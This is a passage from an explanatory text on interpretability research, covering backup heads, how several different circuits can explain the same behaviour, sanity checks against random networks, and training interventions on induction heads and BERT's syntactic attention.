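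One method for finding backup components removes each candidate twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the known components, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. On the name task, removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict. The ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact network. A gradient method applied in both conditions did almost as well as the full procedure, so gradients can find backups if researchers also calculate them after removing the known components.

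Two further tests support the result. When the team removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups. When it removed the name movers but held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. However, on other behaviours, the growth score agreed only weakly with the repair each head carried out. The method also requires researchers to know the main components in advance.

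Heads labeled "backup" relate to the name movers in several ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the documented backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they contribute separately. Another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. A further head hurt the task in the intact model but helped it once the name movers were removed.

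The reverse experiment keeps only a chosen set of components and ablates the rest. With two parts, keeping one preserves the behaviour if either is enough and destroys it if both are needed. Gong and colleagues also required the kept heads to respond to the removal of the name movers as the full model does. The mismatch with the full model was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added their eight selected heads, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. A cruder selection reached 0.18, although removing its heads resembled removing the documented backups much less. A good keep-only result therefore does not prove that researchers have found the right heads.

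Researchers can test every combination of parts in a small group. Yavuz asked three language models questions that need two steps, such as the *Lion King* riddle, where "Simba" is the intermediate answer and "Scar" the final one. Yavuz then gave 12 selected neurons the values they had on a question about the first step alone, which made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Part of this effect was disruption, because values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably. Fewer than 12 neurons were usually enough. On the *Lion King* question, one model needed four, another seven and the third eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference, so more than one circuit may pass the same test. Induction heads can also be redundant.

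### Which questions about shares have an answer

It always makes sense to ask how much a behaviour changes when a component takes a different value. The answer is definite once the researcher specifies the prompts, the measure, the replacement value and the state of the rest of the network, but it does not measure what fraction of the behaviour is due to the component.

Direct effects do divide into definite shares. The residual stream is a sum, so a token's logit splits into contributions from each component, as long as the normalisation factor stays at its original value. These contributions resemble Sober's forces, but they leave out the effects a component has through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

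Assigning each part a share of a behaviour is meaningful only where the parts' effects add up, which researchers can check by removing parts together. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, the sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of removing any subset almost perfectly. Researchers could therefore assign each neuron a fraction of the damage, although the damage was only the loss of a constant signal. In the two-step questions, the sums still explained between 84 and 90 per cent of the variation, but removing a group typically had less effect than the sum of its members' individual effects, so percentages would be approximate.

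When parts interact strongly, as in the name task, no fact about the network determines how to divide the behaviour among them. A Shapley value is still well defined as an average over the orders in which parts are added, but a different way of averaging would give different shares. Researchers can establish which combinations of parts are necessary, which are sufficient and how the effect of one part changes when another is missing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the results should hold on new examples.

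It is easier to tell whether a component belongs in a circuit than to measure how much it contributes. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair seldom hides them, though it can affect borderline cases. Being certain would require testing every combination of components, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Researchers therefore have to guess which components work together. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing groups of heads they already suspected of doing the same job.

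## Why several circuits can explain the same behaviour

GPT-2 small has too many combinations of attention heads to test them all. Researchers can exhaustively search a network with a handful of neurons, but they then find many different circuits that pass the test. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if the data can determine them uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of networks, which are non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations pass the same tests. Two explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

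*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose a circuit counts as an explanation if it reproduces the output when everything outside it is set to zero. Then A alone, B alone, and the pair all qualify. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, even though the network contains both parts, and leaves a tie between A and B.

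Intervening on one part at a time resolves the ambiguity. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the output stays at 1 because B still works, but the A-only circuit predicts 0. The B-only circuit likewise fails when the researcher sets B to 0. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result correctly, so the ambiguity came from the first test.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

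Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in both directions that researchers use.

The first search looked for circuits, then for algorithms that could describe them. The team ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the neuron's activity. Often more than one gate fits. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. A threshold of 0.5 makes the neuron an OR gate, and a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The number of possible interpretations multiplies with each layer. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

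The second search went from algorithm to circuit. It began with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both A and B", and looked for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate values. To test a candidate mapping, the team overwrote those neurons with their activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. This causal test is stricter than checking whether a circuit reproduces the output. The team tried only two of the 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement, yet it found 159 minimal mappings with perfect scores. Both formulas had such mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

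As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. But training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these toy networks but also perform far more tasks, so these results cannot be used to predict how many explanations a language model would have.

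### Different circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the name task in GPT-2. Their search learned which connections to keep, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored the right name above the wrong one on every example when all other connections carried zeros. The circuits shared 96 connections, about 4 per cent of the combined total. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

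The penalty was not the main reason for the variety. Without it, 20 searches from different starting values found circuits that together used 6,560 different connections. Only 20 of these connections appeared in every circuit, and the average connection appeared in about three circuits.

However, a circuit could pass this test just by ranking the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a large network must contain different sets of connections whose contributions add up to nearly the same output. This explains why so many circuits pass, but it also means that a circuit can pass even if the intact model doesn't use it as a separate route. Circuits found with another search method were more alike when the criterion was stricter. The least similar pair overlapped by 6 per cent when the search rewarded only the right answer, and by 34 per cent when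 the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Makou and colleagues tested whether structural differences between circuits correspond to differences in computation. The Pythia models they tested read five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and had to produce the target. The conditions differed only in how common the words were in the training data. Four conditions each used one frequency band, and a control sampled words according to their natural frequency. The team ran three searches per condition on each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

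Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5 per cent within a band and 36.6 per cent between bands. Because of this difference, and because the four larger models had bigger circuits for rarer words, the models at first seemed to have specialised circuits for rare and common words.

To test whether the differences mattered, the team started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band whose connections were added. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy.

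The internal states were interchangeable too. When the team copied the activity at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the four larger models produced the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. Between 87 and 93 per cent of the band-specific connections appeared in only one of three searches, and Makou and colleagues regard them as by-products of the search. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, the team also found different circuits that worked almost equally well across bands.

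This shared core seems to conflict with the almost empty intersection in GPT-2. The search criteria probably explain part of the difference, since the Pythia circuits had to preserve the full output distribution and were not penalised for overlapping. The result also depends on whether "shared" means found in all conditions or in most. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy, far less than the connections found in most conditions did.

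The looser evaluation described earlier, which keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections, would have hidden this. It raised the accuracy of the strict common core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Under this evaluation, an incomplete circuit looks complete, and two circuits with the same components but different connections can't be told apart.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when two existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on feed-forward blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for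 repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This positive control makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, because it shows that the same tests can fail. But the two rules were deliberately easy to separate, so the method might still miss subtler specialisation, such as one connection carrying different features for rare and common words.

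### How the ablation method changes the answer

The value that replaces a removed signal can determine which circuits researchers find. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the name task several times with each type of replacement value, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When they used values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 connections, and 29 per cent of all the connections found appeared in every run. When they used zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections, and 4 per cent appeared in every run.

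In the Pythia experiments, band-specific connections helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than other bands when the team ablated connections using values from other prompts. This advantage was no longer statistically significant with average values and almost vanished with zeros, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method. The evidence for this is limited, because zero ablation reduced accuracy in the larger models so much that little accuracy remained to compare.

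The two methods' results differ most on Yavuz's questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 neurons weakened the right answer, but giving them values from other capital questions did not, because their activity hardly varied. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, which suggests that the neurons played a general role. On two-step questions such as the *Lion King* riddle, both methods had an effect when applied to neurons selected by zeroing. In one Qwen model, values from other questions did about as much damage as zeros.

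Results on the two-step questions also suggest that alternative circuits are more common when the correct answer starts with only a small lead. In 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 logits, the 12 selected neurons included at least two non-overlapping groups that could each change the model's preference. This was true in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead.

Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons are enough to erase it, so the 12 can be divided into four separate groups that each suffice. If the lead is 6.5, seven neurons are needed, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The number of alternatives may therefore depend on how close the model was to changing its answer as well as on how its neurons are organised. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of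 the data, so the finding needs to be tested on new data.

### Plausible results from untrained networks

Some methods produce convincing explanations even when a network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional scenes. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. A similar problem affects saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influence a network's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised.

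Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to recognise from it where the feature was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, features from the trained and random versions received similar scores. The scores fell almost to chance only when the team gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network normally gives the same word the same starting vector, so its activity still carries information about the text.

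Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did equally well when researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four standard designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that some features appeared in only one of two training runs and that these were often interpretable.

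Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on randomised networks. If $T$ is the score for the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores for $B$ randomised ones, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the randomised networks that score at least as well. With 20 of them, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. When the paper applied this test to linear probes on the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. In a Pythia model, probes for the locations of places beat the random baseline clearly in the final layers.

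A high score therefore need not reflect something the network learned. These results do not show that trained networks lack learned features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. Features from their random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only slight similarity between the features of a trained Pythia model and those of a randomised copy.

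Experiments on a learned behaviour are less prone to this problem, because an untrained model cannot complete the name task and a patch therefore has no behaviour to restore. They can still be affected, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that tests that align an algorithm with a network can succeed on random networks if the mapping between the two is flexible enough.

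### Living with several explanations

Researchers have proposed three main replies to non-identifiability. Each removes some disagreements and leaves others.

| Disagreement | Accept any explanation that works | Describe the mechanism more coarsely | Use stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which connections belong to the Pythia copying circuit | Removes it | Removes it | Reduce it |
| Whether A, B or both produce an output | Leaves it if the aim is to disable the behaviour | Removes it only by not naming the parts | Remove it |
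| Which algorithm a small network uses for XOR | Removes it for predicting outputs | Removes it only by not naming an algorithm | Have not removed it so far |
| Whether a feature is a product of training | Leaves it | Leaves it | Can remove it, with a random baseline |

The first, pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, even if other explanations do the same. Physicists already use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism also accept several explanations of one system, usually because the explanations serve different purposes or simplify the system in different ways. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are harder to reconcile because they serve the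 same purpose at the same level of detail.

Whether this matters depends on what people want to do. Two Pythia circuits that work equally well on every frequency band are interchangeable for predicting how the model copies. The A-only and B-only circuits also predict the same outputs, but an engineer who trusted the A-only circuit and removed A to stop the behaviour would find it intact. The pragmatic reply works only if researchers first say which predictions and interventions they care about.

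Researchers can also describe the mechanism at a coarser level than individual connections. They can say that some heads record which token came before each position, and that induction heads use this record to copy the next token. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads belonged to the shared core, so this description fits circuits that differ in many connections. It is also more useful to most readers than a list of several hundred connections.

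A coarse description can hide real differences, though. Makou and colleagues cite experiments on the name task in which the same head carried different signals for different sentence templates. In the XOR network, a description that omits which gates the neurons implement does little more than restate that the network computes XOR.

Of the possible responses to this problem, only stricter tests can show that an explanation is wrong. Intervening on A and B separately eliminates both single-part circuits, and requiring a match with the full output distribution eliminates many of the GPT-2 circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the components it leaves out. Anyone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm needs tests like these to distinguish it from the alternatives.

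Even so, the 159 XOR mappings had already passed a demanding causal test with perfect scores. Simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between such explanations, and one extra neuron is probably not a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the remaining explanations instead of whichever one their method happened to return. For circuits, Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches and keeping only the connections that appear in most of them.

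## Intervening during training to test what makes a structure form

Even a circuit found in every search describes only the finished network. If removing an attention head ruins a language model's grammar, the model may have learned grammar because the head formed, or it may have learned grammar another way and come to rely on the head later.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) compares such leftovers to the human tailbone. A structure can lose its original use but become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a structure may matter only while the network is learning. Chen and colleagues cite research on image classifiers that needed class-selective neurons only early in training. Removing those neurons from the finished classifier would wrongly suggest that they had never mattered.

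### Branching a training run

To learn what a structure's formation caused, researchers need a second training run in which the structure forms differently or not at all. In the basic design, which Barez and colleagues call a forked run, researchers continue training from one checkpoint at least twice, change a single factor in one branch, and compare the resulting models. If the factor has to act from the start of training, they branch from the initial weights.

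Two branches of a training run can diverge even if only their random batches differ. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which Frankle and colleagues restarted training from various checkpoints with different batch noise. Restarts from early checkpoints could end in separate low-loss regions, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between their weights. Restarts from later checkpoints tended to end in the same region. Researchers therefore need to repeat an early intervention more times to separate its effect from noise.

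The usual solution is to compare branches within each seed and then average over seeds. If $m_i$ is the measurement for seed $i$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(m_i^{\text{changed}} - m_i^{\text{unchanged}}\right)$$

Suppose a structure forms at steps 4,000, 9,000 and 6,000 in three unchanged runs, and at steps 3,000, 7,500 and 5,000 in their changed counterparts. The change made the structure form earlier in every pair, by about 1,170 steps on average. A researcher who had only the first unchanged run and the second changed one would conclude that the change delayed formation.

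The timing of an intervention can matter as much as the intervention itself. Achille and colleagues found that poor-quality data left permanent deficits when it was used early in training, but not when it was used later. They called the sensitive stage a critical learning period.

### How an induction head works

Researchers have studied the formation of induction heads more closely than that of almost any other structure. An induction head predicts that a sequence of the form "A B ... A" will continue with B. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, A might be the token "urs" and B the token "leys", which together end the name "Dursleys". The standard circuit uses two heads in different layers:

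1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to A and copies information about it into B's vector. That vector now records that the token is B and that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches any key carrying the information "A came before".
3. The best match is at the position of B, so the head attends there.
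4. The head copies B's identity to the output, which raises the logit of B.

The circuit works for any A and B, including tokens that never appeared together in training. Researchers therefore test for it by repeating a random sequence and measuring each head's prefix-matching score, which is how strongly the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit, because the key at B's position contains no information about the token before it.

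### Timing, and a change of architecture

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

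Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the improvement. In the models that formed the heads, predictions also changed as one would expect from copying. These models became better at completing "Dursleys" after seeing it once, but worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

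Olsson and colleagues recognised that something else could have caused both changes. The models might have learned to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. The researchers also had only about 15 checkpoints for the larger models, so two changes at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

They therefore changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. In their "smeared key" design, each head $h$ mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

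$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

Training sets $\alpha^h$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is 0.3, the key at B's position is 30 per cent B's own and 70 per cent A's. A query for A can then match the key at B's position without relying on an earlier layer.

Smearing the keys was enough to give one-layer models the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, but in deeper models it only made in-context learning appear earlier. The one-layer result counts against the alternative explanation, because a model with one layer cannot have learned to combine layers.

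The experiment doesn't completely isolate induction heads, because information about the previous token may be useful in other ways. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, and that larger models may use other mechanisms as well. In small models without feed-forward blocks, ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They did not run ablations on their largest models.

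### Training without a reward for copying

Many tokens in ordinary text repeat something earlier, so a score based on all tokens may mainly measure copying. In-context learning also includes tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ability to do such tasks also depends on the abrupt formation of induction heads.

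Two models, each with a billion weights, began training from the same starting point. For one, the loss left out every token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the text. The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7 per cent of the data, but training did not reward it for predicting them.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In the changed model only one head did, after a gradual rise over 1,800 steps. By the end of training, the changed model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. A third model, trained for 5,000 steps, skipped as many tokens as the changed model but chose them at random. At that point its accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for the changed model, which got no reward for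 copying. The changed model's lower accuracy was therefore due to which tokens it skipped, not to the smaller amount of feedback.

The changed model still learned tasks like the one about capitals at about the same time as the ordinary model. Over 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. In some tasks the right answer happened to appear in the prompt's examples. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the changed model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. They also recalculated the score based on the 50th and 500th tokens, using only tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden jump then disappeared even in the ordinary model.

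These results are good evidence that this kind of in-context learning did not require the abrupt transition. They don't rule out a role for induction heads, because the intervention weakened the heads without eliminating them. The main comparison used one seed, but similar trends appeared in two more seeds on different hardware and in a larger pair of models.

### Supplying parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied what happens during the transition by training a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to predict its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the answer in the context. For a long plateau it guessed between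 the two labels, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent.

Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and they were largely redundant. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most a percentage point or two. The strongest head alone reached about 98 per cent accuracy, as did the other seven together.

To test whether learning required the extra heads, the team retrained the network with only one second-layer head switched on, once for each of the eight heads. All eight networks learned the task, but later than the full network. Having several heads is therefore a rate-changing cause here. The head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest in the full network, which fits the idea of a race between heads. But the second strongest was among the slowest when trained alone, so the heads must also affect one another.

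To explain the abruptness, Singh and colleagues introduced clamping, which holds part of the network's activity at its ideal value from the first step while the rest learns. They motivate it with a model that learns a product of three quantities. In its simplest form, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$ and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

with matching equations for $b$ and $c$. As in the two-layer linear network, each quantity receives almost no gradient while the others are small. If all the quantities that are still learning start at 0.01 and the clamped ones equal 1, the times are as follows.

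| Quantities left to learn | Time until the product reaches one half |
|---|---|
| One | 0.7 |
| Two | 4.6 |
| Three | 99 |

When only one quantity is left to learn, the loss starts falling immediately and follows a smooth exponential curve, whereas with two or three left, it plateaus near a saddle point. Clamping different parts of the induction circuit can therefore show how many interacting parts it contains.

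| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
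| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the transition. One passes information about the previous token forward, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

Each subcircuit develops smoothly only when the others are already in place. In an ordinary run, copying receives little gradient until matching works, so it too appears to develop suddenly. The team confirmed this by taking checkpoints from an ordinary run, making matching perfect in each, and measuring the remaining loss. This progress measure changed abruptly, although copying had developed smoothly in the clamped run. Measuring saved checkpoints alone would not have shown that copying can develop smoothly.

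The decomposition also helped explain changes in when the full circuit formed. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the full circuit. The three subcircuits appeared across five seeds, although the effect of extra labels was less consistent.

Clamping shows what a network can build around a supplied part. Because the training conditions are artificial, this may differ from what the network would have built by itself. To supply the previous-token step, for example, the team separated two signals that normally share the residual stream, which made the task slightly easier. In another experiment, they forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, and the network still solved the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one.

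Trained parts of a network also don't transfer freely between runs. When Singh and colleagues gave a new network the trained first layer of another, the new network learned much faster if both had started from the same seed. The first layer worked in both cases, but the second layer had to learn where in the residual stream to read the first layer's output.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues intervened on what they called syntactic attention structure in BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In this structure, some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". To measure this structure, they chose the best head for each type of relation and counted how often its strongest link led to the correct word.

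The structure appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. It then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. The model improved sharply only after that on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Both changes remained abrupt when the team replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

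This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the structure, but it doesn't establish it. Across 25 other BERT models that differed only in their seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with grammatical ability. The team therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

$D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$ in any head, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds. Guessing scores 0.50 on the grammar test.

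| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 | Grammar at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Under a permanent penalty, neither the structure nor the sharp improvement in grammar appeared. This is much stronger evidence than the order of events that the improvement depends on the structure. But rewarding the structure made the loss considerably worse and had little effect on grammar. A threshold would explain why more of the structure didn't help, as well as the missing correlation across the 25 models. If all of them had enough of the structure, the remaining differences might not matter. Consistent with a threshold, grammar began to improve in the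 rewarded runs before the structure had finished growing.

By contrast, after the team removed the brief penalty at step 3,000, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better at 100,000 steps. That advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps, so the brief penalty sped up learning without clearly improving the final model.

Chen and colleagues attribute the early gain to competition. When they suppressed syntactic attention, an earlier drop in loss began at about step 6,000, apparently because the model learned to use more distant words. A short penalty may let the model learn some of this before syntactic attention takes over. Removing the penalty during this earlier drop produced the worst models. After a longer penalty, the usual surge in syntactic attention never occurred. The longer penalties resemble a critical learning period, but the brief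 one doesn't, because the model readily acquired syntactic attention once the penalty ended.

### Whether the penalty changed only its target

The penalty applies to attention between grammatically related words, whatever the model uses that attention for. Related words are often close together, so the penalty may also have reduced the model's use of nearby words in general. The suppressed models paid much less attention to nearby words than ordinary BERT did. Their poor grammar could therefore come mainly from losing local context rather than from losing the specialised heads.

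Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may have changed something else linked to the structure. They argue that any such factor must be closely associated with syntactic attention, because the model's grammar always improved after the structure formed, even when they shifted when it formed. However, the model's general use of nearby words might have shifted at the same time as the structure.

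The test results offer some support for their interpretation. On GLUE, a collection of broader language tasks, the permanently suppressed models scored 0.69 at 100,000 steps, compared with 0.74 for ordinary BERT. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had reached 0.73 and ordinary BERT was still at 0.74, while the gap in grammar had widened. But the suppressed models' loss also remained higher, so suppression harmed more than grammar.

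A better test would penalise attention to words that are just as close but grammatically unrelated. If the model still learned grammar under that penalty, local context in general could not be the explanation. Şahin and colleagues skipped randomly chosen tokens for the same purpose, which changed the target of the intervention while keeping its size constant.

### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

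Retraining a language model for every hypothesis takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by patching activity from a checkpoint just after a transition into the checkpoint just before it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size.

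The team gave the models short prompts that required them to repeat a string, complete a word seen earlier, continue a numbered list or identify the right name in a sentence like the one about Mary and John. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token first. The timing varied greatly between seeds, though larger models generally learned earlier. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million weights.

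For each head they patched, the team combined the later checkpoint's attention weights $S$ on the same prompt with the earlier checkpoint's values $V$:

$$\text{output} = S_{\text{after}}\, V_{\text{before}}$$

The team kept all the model's own weights as they were before the transition. They patched each head separately, ranked the heads by how much they raised the probability of the right answer, and then patched the top 16 together. This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints. On the string task, one of these heads had switched from attending nearly uniformly to attending to the previous token, and another had begun attending to the token it should copy.

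The earlier checkpoint could therefore already produce the answer given the right attention patterns, so in this limited sense attention was the bottleneck. The result resembles the clamping experiments in which every other part of the circuit was in place, except that here the other parts had formed on their own during training.

One weakness is that the team chose and tested the heads on the same prompt. In a model with hundreds of heads, some will raise the right answer's probability by chance, and the top 16 will include those with the largest chance effects. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), another study of copying heads, avoids this problem by using separate prompts to choose the heads, construct the replacement activity and measure the effect. Baherwani and colleagues did compare the heads chosen for different prompts in the largest model. Two prompts shared about 6 of their 16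 heads on average, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but the overlap was close to chance for one seed.

The patch also transfers more than what the head itself learned. Attention weights depend on queries and keys, which depend on everything earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so a better pattern in a late head may reflect a change in an early feed-forward block. The neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example posed the same problem. Many other parts of the network could also have changed in the long gap between two Pythia checkpoints.

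### Tasks with a known attention pattern

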